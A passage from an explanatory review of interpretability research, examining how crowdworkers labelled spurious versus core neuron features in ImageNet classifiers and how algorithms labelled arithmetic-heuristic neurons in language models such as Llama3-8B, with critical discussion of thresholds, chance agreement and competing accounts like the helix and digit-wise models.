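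The layer has 2,048 neurons, far too many for people to inspect for every class, so the researchers needed a shortlist. The network's score for a class is a sum in which each neuron contributes its activation times a weight. The importance of neuron $j$ for class $i$ is its average contribution:

$$IV_{i,j} = \bar{r}_j(i) \times w_{i,j}$$

Here $\bar{r}_j(i)$ is the neuron's mean activation over the training images that the network assigns to class $i$, and $w_{i,j}$ is the weight connecting the neuron to that class. Suppose a neuron for water has a mean activation of 2.0 on pictures the network classifies as "drake" (a male duck), and a weight of 0.3. Its importance is 2.0 × 0.3 = 0.6. A neuron for green heads with a mean activation of 0.5 and a weight of 0.8 has an importance of 0.4. The water neuron ranks higher despite its smaller weight because it is more active on these pictures.

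Workers labelled the five most important neurons for each class. This shortlist excludes dead ends, because a neuron that contributes nothing to a class won't be among its top five. It can also miss a cue that strongly affects only a minority of pictures, because importance is averaged across pictures.

### Five workers, three possible answers

For each pair of a class and a neuron, the workers saw two panels. The first showed the five images that most activated the neuron, out of those the network had assigned to the class. Each image came with a heatmap marking the region responsible for the activation in red, and a copy altered to increase the activation. The second panel described the class with its names, a definition, Wikipedia links and three example photographs.

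The workers then said whether the red region was mainly on part of the main object, on a separate object or on the background. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and had to give a written reason. Five workers judged each pair. If at least three of them chose "separate object" or "background", in any combination, the feature counted as spurious.

Singla and Feizi included the altered copies for cases where the red region covers two things, such as a cougar and some wires. The workers seem to have relied on the copies very little. In their written reasons, they mentioned the "highlighted" images more than 1,200 times and the "amplified" ones 29 times.

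The questionnaire gave sample answers, many of them about ImageNet classes, such as that a tree branch is not part of a bird and that water is in the background of an albatross. So the workers were applying a distinction between core and spurious features that the researchers had already made, and for a few classes they had more or less seen the answer.

The first study covered 232 classes, or 1,160 pairs, and the workers labelled 160 of the pairs (14%) spurious. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the labelling to all 1,000 classes and found a similar share, with 630 spurious pairs (13%) and 4,370 core ones. The first study's share could easily have been unrepresentative, because Singla and Feizi had picked classes on which two networks did especially well or especially badly.

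The spurious pairs are spread over 357 classes. For 15 classes, all five features were spurious. The first study had already found this for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt". This is unsurprising, since few people photograph a seatbelt, for example, without the rest of the car. The other 643 classes may also have spurious cues. In the first study, spurious labels were more common among the fourth and fifth most important neurons than among the top three, so a longer shortlist would probably have revealed more.

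### Checking the heatmaps and checking the workers

The workers labelled each neuron after seeing five images, but the researchers wanted to mark its feature in many more. They therefore ran a second study to check whether the heatmaps still highlighted the same feature in images that activated the neuron less.

In the extended version, Singla and colleagues took the 260 images of each class that activated the neuron most, about a fifth of the class, and showed workers 15 of them in three panels. The workers judged whether the heatmaps focused on the same visual attribute throughout. They agreed that it did for 96.48% of the core pairs but only 86.83% of the spurious ones. The main text defines agreement as a majority of the five workers, while an appendix requires four. For the other 83 of the 630 spurious pairs, the heatmaps on further images may not reliably show the cue the workers had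 labelled. A plausible reason for the lower rate among spurious pairs is that a spurious cue, such as a flower in pictures of bees, appears in only some images of the class.

These percentages don't measure agreement about the labels, because nobody in the second study judged whether a feature was core or spurious. A feature could pass even if the original vote had been three to two. Neither Singla and Feizi nor Singla and colleagues report how often the five workers agreed, either as a raw percentage or as a chance-corrected figure like Cohen's kappa.

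The votes are public, however, on a website described in *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022). The paper prints the votes for one feature of the class "Alpine ibex". Two workers thought the red region was on the animal, and one of them specified its legs and head. The other three thought it was on the background or a separate object, and two of them named the mountain. The feature was therefore labelled spurious by one vote, but its label looks as firm as the one for the barn spider's legs, which all five workers placed on the main object.

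### Adding noise to a drake

The labels describe what a neuron in the adversarially trained network responds to. To test whether another network uses the same part of the picture, Singla and Feizi corrupt that part and measure how much accuracy falls:

$$x' = x + \sigma\,(z \odot m)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $z$ is random noise, and $m$ is a mask made from the heatmap, with values near 1 where the feature is and near 0 elsewhere. The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. They mostly used $\sigma = 0.25$, which leaves the content recognisable. They decided against blacking out the region because a network that has never seen black patches might fail because of the patch itself.

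An ordinary ResNet-50 recognised 95.4% of the drakes. Adding noise to either of the two spurious regions, one of which is the water, lowered its accuracy by more than 40 percentage points, while adding noise to any of the three core regions, such as the bird's head, lowered it by less than 5. The network therefore seems to have recognised ducks mainly by the water.

But equal $\sigma$ does not mean equal noise. Heatmaps differ in extent and intensity, and in the published examples the spurious regions received more noise in total. An appendix repeats the test with stronger noise on the core regions, so that both kinds of region receive about the same amount:

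| Class | Spurious region, $\sigma = 0.25$ | Core region, $\sigma = 0.25$ | Core region, matched noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 41.5 and 46.2 | 0 to 4.6 | 7.7 to 16.9 |
| Ostrich | 20.0 | 0 | 6.2 |
| House finch | 24.6 | 3.1 | 60.0 |
| Coucal | 27.7 | 0 | 41.5 |
| Jacamar | 21.5 | 0 | 38.5 |

The figures are drops in accuracy, in percentage points. Singla and Feizi describe the matched results as similar to the original ones. That description is fair for the drake and the ostrich, although the drake's gap shrinks. For the other three birds, the result reverses and the core region matters more.

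In the paper's headline count, noise on some spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core region in 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious feature. This count also uses unmatched noise, and one such pair of regions is enough for a class to qualify. Averaged over classes, four standard networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on core regions as from noise on spurious ones.

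Singla and colleagues later listed further problems: the core and spurious tests used different images, the spurious heatmaps were less reliable, and the two kinds of mask could overlap. Their revised test uses only the core mask, enlarged to cover more of the object, and treats everything outside it as spurious. It measures core accuracy by adding noise outside the core region, and spurious accuracy by adding noise inside it.

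A network that shrugs off noise anywhere will have a small gap between the two, whatever it relies on. The revised test therefore divides the gap by the largest gap possible at that network's average accuracy, $\bar{a}$:

$$\mathrm{RCS} = \frac{acc_{core} - acc_{spurious}}{2\min(\bar{a},\, 1-\bar{a})}$$

The ordinary ResNet-50 has a core accuracy of 84.5% and a spurious accuracy of 57.6%, a gap of 26.9 points and an average of 71.0%. The largest possible gap at that average is 57.9 points, so its relative core sensitivity (RCS) is 0.46. Across 42 networks, the average RCS was 0.41 for convolutional networks and 0.23 for transformers. Transformer versions of CLIP scored lowest. CLIP is an OpenAI model that matches images to text descriptions, and the researchers used it without any training on ImageNet labels.

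The labels can also guide training. Singla and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on images with noise added to the non-core regions, and penalized sensitivity to those regions. Core accuracy rose from 52% to 64%, with no loss of ordinary accuracy. Some of the gain may come from practice with noise, since the test for core accuracy corrupts images in the same way. The penalty alone raised core accuracy by only about 2 points.

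### Ranking real photographs instead

Wang and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the extended dataset, came to distrust the noise test. Noisy patches make images less natural, the results depend heavily on the strength of the noise, and only some newer networks have been trained on noisy images. Their alternative sorts unaltered photographs by how strongly the spurious cues appear.

The spuriosity of an image $x$ for class $c$ is

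$$\frac{1}{|S(c)|}\sum_{i \in S(c)} \frac{r_i(x) - \mu_{ic}}{\sigma_{ic}}$$

where $S(c)$ is the set of neurons that workers labelled spurious for the class, $r_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ on the image, and $\mu_{ic}$ and $\sigma_{ic}$ are that neuron's mean and standard deviation over the class. Otters in water score high, for example, and otters on land score low. The spurious gap is a network's accuracy on the ten highest-ranked validation images of a class minus its accuracy on the ten lowest.

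All 89 networks that Wang and colleagues tested had a positive average gap, mostly between 10 and 30 points. This evidence is more realistic than that from the noise test but less controlled, because an otter on land may be harder to recognise for reasons unrelated to the missing water, such as an unusual pose.

The two tests use the same labels, but whether CLIP is found to rely on spurious features depends on the test. In the noise test, it appeared to rely on spurious regions more than any other kind of network. On real photographs, its accuracy without the spurious cues exceeded what its accuracy with them would predict, by a wider margin than for any other group. The second test seems the better guide to how a network would behave on photographs. In both tests, adversarial training increased reliance on spurious cues.

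The workers labelled the neurons of one unusual network, and the researchers then used those labels to judge others. Wang and colleagues answer objections to this by arguing that the cues come from the data, so networks that learn from the same data will pick up much the same cues. They compared the gaps class by class for each pair of networks and found an average correlation of 0.69. The gaps also varied about three times as much between classes as between networks.

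This is decent support for the reply, but it has limits. A correlation of 0.69 means one network's gaps account for roughly half of the variation in another's. The CLIP models without ImageNet training matched the other networks least, as one would expect if the labels describe ImageNet as much as they describe networks. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that they will miss any cue that other networks use but the adversarially trained one doesn't.

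The labels are useful in practice for ImageNet networks. Wang and colleagues retrained only the last layer of five networks on the 100 lowest-ranked images in each affected class. The average gap fell below 5 points, while overall accuracy dropped by 1 to 3 points. Retraining on random images from the same classes did not close the gap.

### What "part of the object" leaves out

In their first trials, Singla and Feizi told workers that a feature was spurious if it could be removed without changing the object's label. Workers reasonably marked "limbs" as spurious for dogs, since a dog without visible limbs is still recognisably a dog. This definition is close to the necessity test that Joshi and colleagues applied to words, and it works badly for objects with many parts because hardly any single part is necessary. Singla and Feizi then asked instead whether the feature was part of the object,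 which made limbs core.

The new wording handles the dog example but differs from the formal definition, which includes the word "always". Crowdworkers only had to judge whether the red region was on some part of the main object. That part can be hidden or outside the frame in other images, and it may not help tell one class from another. Feathers, for example, don't distinguish ducks from geese. A core label therefore doesn't establish that relying on the feature improves results.

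A spurious label also does not establish that relying on the feature makes results worse. Singla and colleagues describe a photograph in which most of a matchstick is outside the frame. The adversarially trained network recognised the matchstick from the flame, a spurious feature that was useful here. In another picture, the same network mistook a fireboat for an airship because of what looks like a cloudy sky.

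They also looked for this pattern in the 324 classes that had both kinds of feature, comparing images that the network correctly assigned to each class with images that it wrongly assigned to it. In 84 classes, the wrongly assigned images had stronger spurious features and weaker core features, which suggests that the spurious features caused the errors. In 17 classes the reverse was true, and the spurious features helped to distinguish correct assignments from wrong ones. By this report's criteria, the features labelled "spurious" were misleading in the 84 classes and useful in the 17. The other 223 classes showed neither pattern.

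Whether a feature is core or spurious depends on the class. A mountain feature is spurious for "ski" and "marmot" but core for "volcano" and "valley". Wang and colleagues found that 63.8% of the spurious features were core for some other class.

This overlap explains why networks did worse in 15.7% of the classes studied when the spurious cue was present. For "car wheel", accuracy was 54.2 points lower on the images with the strongest cues. The cue was the body of the car, and an image that shows much of the body is arguably an image of a car. In the five classes where this effect was strongest, 80% of the images with the strongest cues contained objects from more than one class, compared with 8% of those with the weakest. Some of the networks' errors on these images are probably due to the dataset's labels.

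Other cues have no specific location in the image, so a heatmap can't mark them. Singla and Feizi acknowledge that their method might miss signals such as gender or race. Wang and colleagues partly addressed this problem by also looking at the images that activate a neuron least. In a task that involved telling blond from brown hair, the heatmaps showed only that some neurons responded to faces. The people in the most and least activating images differed in apparent race, which suggested that the cue was skin colour. Someone still had to notice this difference, and a cue such as overall lighting could be harder to spot.

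Even when a heatmap highlights the right region, it doesn't show which property of that region the network uses. Wang and colleagues removed colour, texture or shape separately by turning regions grey, blurring them, or cutting them into patches and rotating the patches. For the European green lizard, the colour of the body mattered most. For a bookcase, the shape of the books mattered most, and the network classified the image as "tobacco shop" when the patches were rotated. The workers' labels can't distinguish reliance on colour from reliance on shape, since "part of the lizard" is the right label whether the network uses the lizard's colour or its outline.

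### A stricter test, for cues that are enough on their own

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, think that many spurious features do little harm, since people use context too. They reserve "harmful" for a cue that makes the network predict a class by itself, even when no object of that class is in the picture. This is much closer to what "misleading" means in this report, because it concerns how the network uses the cue.

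They also look for cues in combinations of neurons rather than in single neurons. They find these combinations with a principal component analysis of the neurons' contributions to the class score, which captures how pictures within a class vary. For each combination, they start from a plain grey image and alter it to increase that combination's contribution. If the resulting image shows a bird feeder and no bird, and the network classifies it as a hummingbird with high confidence, the feeder is probably a harmful cue.

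One machine-learning researcher reviewed ten combinations for each of the 1,000 classes, which took about 13 hours, and marked 337 as spurious. A second person checked those 337 and removed 15, leaving 322 cues in 233 classes. Nobody rechecked the other combinations, so it is unknown how many spurious cues the first person missed.

The earlier shortlist missed a spurious feature of the hummingbird class, the feeder. A feeder is clearly visible in about 15% of the training pictures, and part of one appears in another 15%. When Neuhaus and colleagues examined the network that Singla and Feizi had used, its five most important neurons for the class all responded to similar sets of pictures, and none revealed the feeder. They found it in the same network using their own method. Salient ImageNet also has no spurious feature for "freight car", although its questionnaire had given graffiti on a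 freight car as an example of a separate object.

The more convincing part of their work is a test on real photographs that contain the cue but not the object. They searched for these in a collection of 9 million photographs and, where necessary, on Flickr. Four networks, three of them ordinary, classified feeders without birds as "hummingbird", graffiti as "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves as "koala". Even bees on a feeder were classified as hummingbirds, although "bee" is one of the available classes.

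To compare more networks, Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 such pictures for each of 100 cues. Their score is the probability that a network rates a real picture of the class higher for that class than a picture with only the cue, so 1 means no confusion and 0.5 is chance. Their adversarially trained network scored 0.63, and ordinary networks trained only on ImageNet scored between about 0.80 and 0.88. Each picture had to fool at least two of four chosen networks to be included, so the scores are better for comparing networks than for estimating how often a cue would cause errors in everyday use.

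Some of the cues, including bird feeders and flags, have their own classes in a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes. A network that has learned "bird feeder" as a separate class should be less likely to treat one as a sign of a hummingbird. Prior training on the larger set raised one transformer's score from 0.85 to 0.92, but reliance on the cue remained strong for classes such as "flagpole" and "bookshop".

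## Arithmetic heuristics sorted by an algorithm

In the image studies, people looked at what activated each neuron and chose a label. With arithmetic, a program can assign the labels, because it can generate every problem within a range and check which ones activate a neuron. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, labelled thousands of neurons this way. They conclude that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", rather than by following a general procedure, like the column subtraction children learn at school, or by recalling memorised answers. Each heuristic makes some answers slightly more likely, and the model usually gets the right answer because many heuristics raise its likelihood.

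The study focuses on Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, and repeats the main experiments on three other models. The models had to complete problems such as "226 - 68 =" without writing out their working. Both operands (the numbers in the calculation) were between 0 and 300, and the answer had to be a single token, the unit of text that a model reads and writes.

### From one problem to 3,200 neurons

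The two main kinds of component in these models are attention heads, which copy information from one position in the text to another, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are banks of neurons that process each position separately. Nikankin and colleagues used activation patching to find the components that matter for arithmetic. While the model processed "226 - 68 =", they replaced one component's activation with its activation on a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =". They measured how far the probabilities shifted from 158, the right answer, towards 38, the answer to the other problem.

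Only a few attention heads had much effect. They copy the operands and the operator to the final position, where the MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer. The 200 most influential neurons in each of these layers, about 1.5% of the total, were enough to get the right answers. The algorithm labelled these neurons, 3,200 for each operator across the 16 layers.

As in the ImageNet work, the shortlist limits which labels can appear. Nikankin and colleagues ranked neurons by their effect on problems that the model answers correctly. A neuron that has no effect won't be shortlisted, and one that mostly causes errors probably won't be either.

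One neuron on the list, in layer 24, is highly active on subtraction problems whose result is between 150 and 180. When a neuron is active, it adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state, and researchers can estimate which output tokens that vector makes more likely. This neuron's vector promotes the numbers from 150 to 180. On "226 - 68 =", it makes the correct answer, 158, more likely, but also 157 and 171, so it can't determine the answer alone.

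Suppose a second neuron favours results ending in 8, and a third favours results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two neurons together favour 158, 168 and 178, and the third favours only 158 among these. In the real model, many more neurons each add a little to the score of 158. Whether any one neuron is useful depends on what the others do.

### Five types of rule

Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activation on a grid, with one operand along each side, and looked for recognisable shapes by eye. They used these shapes to define five types of heuristic.

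| Type | The neuron is active when... | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | an operand or the result lies in an interval | the result is between 150 and 180 |
| Modulo | an operand or the result leaves a certain remainder | the result of a multiplication is a multiple of 13 |
| Pattern | the digits of an operand or the result fit a template | an operand has a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place |
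| Identical operands | the two operands are equal | 68 − 68, where such neurons can promote the answer 0 |
| Multi-result | the result is one of two to four unrelated numbers (division only) | the result is 1, 2, 7 or 8 |

They also distinguish direct from indirect heuristics. A direct heuristic's activation depends on both operands, and its vector promotes the matching results, as with the neuron for 150 to 180. An indirect heuristic's activation depends on one operand. Its vector often carries information for later layers, such as that the first operand is even, rather than promoting particular answers.

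These categories describe what a neuron responds to and, for direct heuristics, which answers it promotes. They don't indicate whether a rule is good.

### How the algorithm assigns a label

For each neuron and each candidate rule, the algorithm goes through these steps:

1. Run the model on all the problems for one operator and record the neuron's activation on each.
2. If the rule is direct, multiply each activation by how strongly the neuron's vector promotes the correct answer to that problem. If the rule is indirect, skip this step.
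3. List the problems that the rule covers, and call their number $k$.
4. List the $k$ problems on which the neuron has the highest values.
5. Count the problems that appear on both lists and divide by $k$. If the result is at least 0.6, the neuron gets the label.

With operands up to 300, there are 45,451 subtraction problems whose result isn't negative, and 4,216 of them have a result from 150 to 180. A neuron gets the label for that range only if at least 2,530 of those 4,216 problems are among its top 4,216.

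A neuron with no connection to this rule would score about 0.09, because the rule covers about 9% of the problems, so a score of 0.6 is strong evidence of a match. But the rule "the first operand is even" covers about half of the problems, so an unrelated neuron would score about 0.5. The fixed threshold is therefore much easier to reach for broad rules than for narrow ones. Cohen's kappa corrects for this kind of chance agreement between human annotators, but the algorithm makes no such correction.

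Nikankin and colleagues had no correct labels to compare the algorithm's with, so they couldn't measure its accuracy directly. They chose a threshold of 0.6 as a compromise between false matches and missed ones, and estimated the number of each by hand. So people used their judgement to set the threshold as well as the categories.

The algorithm can give one neuron several labels. For example, one addition neuron in layer 16 has three: first operand from 0 to 50, first operand from 0 to 100, and second operand from 0 to 100. These may all approximate a single pattern, such as "both operands are fairly small". The candidate ranges are also coarse, so a neuron active from 105 to 205 gets the label "100 to 200".

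The algorithm gave at least one label to 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operator. This is a high share, but the algorithm had many candidate rules to try. The modulo type alone allows 83 combinations of divisor and remainder for each number in the problem. The other 9% also affect the model's answers, but Nikankin and colleagues found no clear pattern in their activations. They acknowledge that they may be imposing human concepts on the model.

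### Ablating the labelled neurons

To test whether the model uses the labelled rules, Nikankin and colleagues first switched off all the neurons labelled with a given rule. They then tested the model on 100 problems that the rule covers and 100 that it doesn't. Accuracy on the covered problems fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it generally fell less on the others.

The paper gives two reasons why accuracy didn't fall further. Some neurons don't activate on problems their rule covers, so they weren't contributing to those answers. Each problem also falls under several rules, so the remaining neurons can often still produce the right answer.

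In a second experiment, the researchers started from a problem, identified the rules that cover it, and switched off the neurons that best match those rules. Accuracy dropped much more than when they switched off the same number of neurons belonging to other rules. This happened in all four models, although the effect was weaker in the two older ones, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J.

The labels therefore predict which neurons matter for a problem, but this is weaker evidence that the neurons carry out the named rules. The algorithm labels a neuron with a rule because the neuron is most active on the problems that the rule covers, and switching off a very active neuron usually changes the output more than switching off a nearly inactive one. Another description that predicted the neuron's activity equally well, such as "both operands are fairly small", would pass the same test.

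Nikankin and colleagues also compared 50 problems that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more associated heuristic neurons on average, though the researchers had expected that too few heuristics might cause the errors. But the neurons promoted the correct answer slightly less strongly on those problems. This is only a tentative explanation for the errors, because the difference was small and the sample was only 100 problems. Still, the results suggest that the number of rules that apply to a problem is a poor guide to whether the model will solve it.

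### Heuristics that training left behind

The developers of Pythia-6.9B published copies of the model saved during training, so researchers can see when heuristics appear. Nikankin and colleagues examined copies at intervals of 10,000 training steps, from step 23,000, where the model first did reasonably well at arithmetic, to step 143,000. The share of neurons that already had the same label as in the finished model rose gradually.

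On average across the copies, the neurons that kept their labels to the end accounted for 79% of the heuristics' contribution to accuracy. The rest came from neurons whose heuristics don't appear in the finished model. Nikankin and colleagues describe these heuristics as slowly becoming vestigial.

A vestigial heuristic is a dead end in the sense that the model stopped using it during training. Unlike an idle rule, it contributed for a time. The comparison can't rule out that it also helped the model reach its final set of heuristics.

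The comparison also tracks individual neurons rather than the rules they implement. If the rule for results from 150 to 180 moved from one neuron to another, the comparison would count one heuristic as lost and another as gained, even though the model had used the same rule throughout. It could therefore overstate the share of rules that the model abandoned.

Pythia-6.9B is also weak at arithmetic. On problems with operands up to 300, the finished model got 30% of the additions right, 27% of the multiplications and only 4% of the subtractions. It got 75% of the divisions right, but half of those have the answer 0. Llama3-8B scored between 84% and 97% on each operator. Rules may appear and disappear differently in a model that learns the task well.

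### Transfer to another operator

Nikankin and colleagues labelled the neurons separately for each operator because the important neurons differ. They write that roughly 45% of each operator's important neurons are unique to it. In their appendix, they base this on an average overlap of 54% between any two operators' sets of important neurons, calculated as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either.

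That measurement implies more sharing than the 45% suggests. Each set has 3,200 neurons, so a 54% overlap means that two sets share about 2,240 neurons, or 70% of each. The 45% seems to be the share of neurons in the two sets combined that belong to only one set. Probably no more than 30% of an operator's neurons are unique to it.

Even so, a shared neuron may not do the same thing for both operators. A neuron that promotes results from 150 to 180 in subtraction might respond to something else in multiplication, and its label for subtraction wouldn't show this.

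### Transfer to code and word problems

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama models the same calculations as symbols, as Python code and as word problems. Accuracy differed greatly between the three formats. Llama-3-8B, for example, solved 75% of the multiplications in symbols, 97% in code and 65% in words.

In each format, they found the 200 most influential neurons per layer, much as Nikankin and colleagues did. Many of the top neurons were the same in all three formats. Keeping only the shared neurons in the later MLPs preserved most of the model's performance on addition and subtraction, while removing them quickly destroyed it.

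Naganna and colleagues then took calculations that Llama-3-8B solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. For addition and subtraction, this corrected over 97% of the errors with about 50 neurons per layer. They conclude that the errors occur because the same neurons are in a different state, not because the model uses different neurons.

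The experiment shows that the shared neurons can deliver the answer in either format, but it provides less evidence about why the model failed. In the successful run, these neurons are already promoting the right answer, so copying their activations could correct an error that began anywhere earlier in the network. For example, the attention heads might have failed to pick out the right numbers from the word problem.

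The labels transferred less well across formats than the neurons did. Naganna and colleagues ran the labelling algorithm on the shared neurons in each format and grouped the labels into families such as "result range" and "operand pattern". To compare two formats, they divided the number of families a neuron had in both by the number it had in either. A neuron with "result range" and "result modulo" in symbols, but "result range" and "result pattern" in code, would score one third. The average score in Llama-3-8B was 0.75. Only 30.6% of the neurons had exactly the same families in all three formats.

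Some agreement would occur by chance, because a few families are very common. Naganna and colleagues estimated this chance agreement by shuffling the labels among the neurons. The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B. The last column applies the formula for Cohen's kappa to their overlap scores.

| Operator | Same families in all three formats | By chance | Overlap between two formats | By chance | Overlap corrected for chance |
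|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 53.9% | 5.2% | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| Subtraction | 23.5% | 0.9% | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Multiplication | 20.1% | 2.4% | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Division | 24.8% | 2.1% | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.37 |

The overlap scores in this comparison average 0.66, lower than the 0.75 that Naganna and colleagues emphasise. The gap is largest for division (0.49 against 0.67). Multiplication has the highest overlap in the table, but more than half of the possible overlap would occur by chance.

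About 70% of the shared neurons gain or lose at least one heuristic family between formats, so Naganna and colleagues go too far in saying that these neurons "consistently belong to the same heuristic families across formats". The families are also broad. A neuron could respond to results near 150 in symbols and near 300 in code, and it would still be in the "result range" family for both.

However, exact agreement is a strict test for labels that depend on a threshold. If a neuron's score for a rule drops from 0.61 to 0.59 between formats, the neuron loses the label although its behaviour has barely changed. Agreement is also far above chance for every operator. It seems that a shared neuron usually keeps part of its role when the format changes, but that its full list of labels describes it only in the format where the algorithm assigned them.

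Smaller models had less stable labels. On average, about 23% of neurons had exactly the same families in the 3-billion-parameter model and 17% in the 1-billion-parameter one.

### A formal definition, tested on quantities

Nikankin and colleagues describe their heuristics by example. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, give a formal definition. They study questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" Let $g$ be the correct rule, which picks the larger quantity every time. A rule $f$ based on simple cues is a heuristic if it gives a different answer for at least one pair of quantities:

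$$f(a, b) \neq g(a, b) \ \text{ for some quantities } a \text{ and } b$$

"Pick the larger number" is a heuristic because it wrongly picks 110 cm over 1.2 m. "Pick the larger unit" gets this question right, but it is also a heuristic because it would wrongly pick 1.2 m over 130 cm. One wrong answer is enough to make a rule a heuristic, so the definition covers rules that almost always help as well as rules that rarely do.

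The correct rule depends on what Sasaki and colleagues call the quantity margin. If the numbers are $r_1$ and $r_2$, and the sizes of their units are $s_1$ and $s_2$, the margin is

$$QM = (\log r_1 - \log r_2) + (\log s_1 - \log s_2)$$

The first quantity is larger if the margin is positive and smaller if it is negative. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the difference between the numbers contributes about 1.96 and the difference between the units contributes −2. The margin is about −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly larger.

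Sasaki and colleagues use "heuristic aggregation" for a weighted sum of cues, $A = \sum_j w_j c_j$. The number difference and the unit difference are each heuristics on their own, but adding them with equal weights gives the margin, which always gives the right answer. To show that a model relies on heuristics, one therefore has to show both that it uses these two cues and that it combines them inexactly.

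The seven models that Sasaki and colleagues tested, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, were accurate when the margin was large and much less accurate when it was close to zero. The researchers then fitted linear formulas to predict how strongly a model would favour one quantity over the other. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, on metric lengths. Each figure is an $R^2$ score, the share of the variation in the model's preferences that a formula predicts on new examples. In the close comparisons, the larger quantity is at most about 1.6 times the smaller.

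| What the formula uses | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The quantity margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| The exact number and unit differences | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Only which number is larger and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |
| All the heuristic cues they considered | 0.886 | 0.687 |

In close comparisons, the exact differences predict almost none of the model's preferences, while knowing which side has the larger number and which has the larger unit predicts most of them. This is good evidence that the model uses heuristics. The same heuristic can be useful for one question and misleading for another. For example, a model that leaned towards the larger unit would be right that 1.2 m is longer than 110 cm, but would wrongly judge it longer than 130 cm.

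Sasaki and colleagues also found directions in the model's activations that correspond to the number difference and the unit difference. They replaced the activations along these directions with values from other questions and checked whether the answer changed as expected. This worked better than the same intervention on the two lengths converted to a common scale. However, they calculated the expected answer by adding the two differences exactly. The intervention therefore supports the claim that the model represents these differences, but the evidence that it combines them crudely comes from the formulas.

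These results concern answers that a model gives immediately. Sasaki and colleagues found that a Qwen3 model trained to reason in writing often converted the units explicitly in its output. A model may use rough cues for a quick answer and an exact method when it can write out its reasoning.

### Two rival accounts of addition

Other researchers studied some of the same models and found something closer to an algorithm. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B adding numbers below 100. They argue that the models represent each number as a point on a helix, which combines a straight line with circles. The line tracks the number's size. Each circle works like a clock face, with positions that repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers.

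On this account, the model adds two numbers by adding their angles. Take 27 + 35. On the circle with a period of 10, 27 sits at seven tenths of a turn and 35 at five tenths. Together they make one full turn and two tenths, so the answer ends in 2. On the circle with a period of 100, the angles add up to 62 hundredths of a turn, which gives 62. A network can carry out this step by multiplying and adding coordinates, because

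$$\cos(x + y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on an addition with the wrong first number, then replaced the model's representation of that number with the helix for the right one. This raised the score of the correct answer by 7.21 on average, compared with 8.34 when they used the model's own representation of the right number and 6.13 when they used a standard statistical summary with the same number of dimensions as the helix. The helix therefore captures most of the information the model uses for addition. The helix did worse than the statistical summary on three of five other tasks, including integer division and multiplication by 1.5, so number representations probably have further structure.

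Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, propose that models work digit by digit. They report separate groups of MLP neurons for the units, tens and hundreds, and intervening on one group changes the corresponding digit of the answer. They found such groups both in models that read long numbers one digit at a time and in models that read them as a single token. Nikankin and colleagues studied only the second kind, which they acknowledge as a limitation. The groups can't be entirely independent if the answers are to be right. In 226 − 68, for example, the tens digit of the answer depends on the units, because subtracting 8 from 6 requires borrowing a ten.

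The three accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. If a neuron is active whenever the result of an addition ends in 2, the labelling algorithm would label it a pattern heuristic. Kantamneni and Tegmark could describe it as reading the circle with a period of 10, and Baeumel and colleagues could place it in the group for units. All three descriptions could be correct, so the label depends partly on which descriptions the researchers thought to try.

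The accounts differ on whether the neurons form a system. If the neurons for 2, 3 and 4 read the same circle, one short description covers them all, and "unrelated rules" is the wrong summary. The helix is good evidence of such a system for adding small numbers. It explains less about a multiplication neuron that responds to multiples of 13, which matches none of the four periods. Nikankin and colleagues had already argued, in reply to earlier work on addition, that periodic features are only part of a more complex mechanism.

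Arithmetic errors don't prove that a model lacks an algorithm, because a network can carry one out imprecisely. Nikankin and colleagues contrast Llama3-8B's errors with the reliability of a true algorithm, but GPT-J got only 80.5% of the additions right in the experiments that support the clock account.

### The Othello precedent

In the interim report *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), Karvonen, Rager and two co-authors had already studied the same question in a small language model trained on random legal games of the board game Othello. The model predicts legal next moves, and previous work had shown that it tracks the state of the board. The researchers wanted to know how it does this.

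There is evidence that the model uses many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board. When a player places a piece on A4 and the squares B4 and C4 are occupied, one rule shifts the model's estimate towards B4, C4 and D4 belonging to the opponent. The rule is wrong if B4 or C4 belongs to the player whose turn it is, but later layers then correct the estimate. The rule can therefore be misleading within the network while the final answer is still right.

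The researchers also labelled neurons by the arrangements of pieces that activate them. There are 1,036 arrangements that can make a move legal. For 75% of these, they found a neuron in one of three middle layers that almost perfectly detects a small group containing that arrangement, scoring above 0.99 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. This threshold is much stricter than the 0.6 in the arithmetic work, though the researchers could use Othello's exact rules to work out which arrangements to look for.

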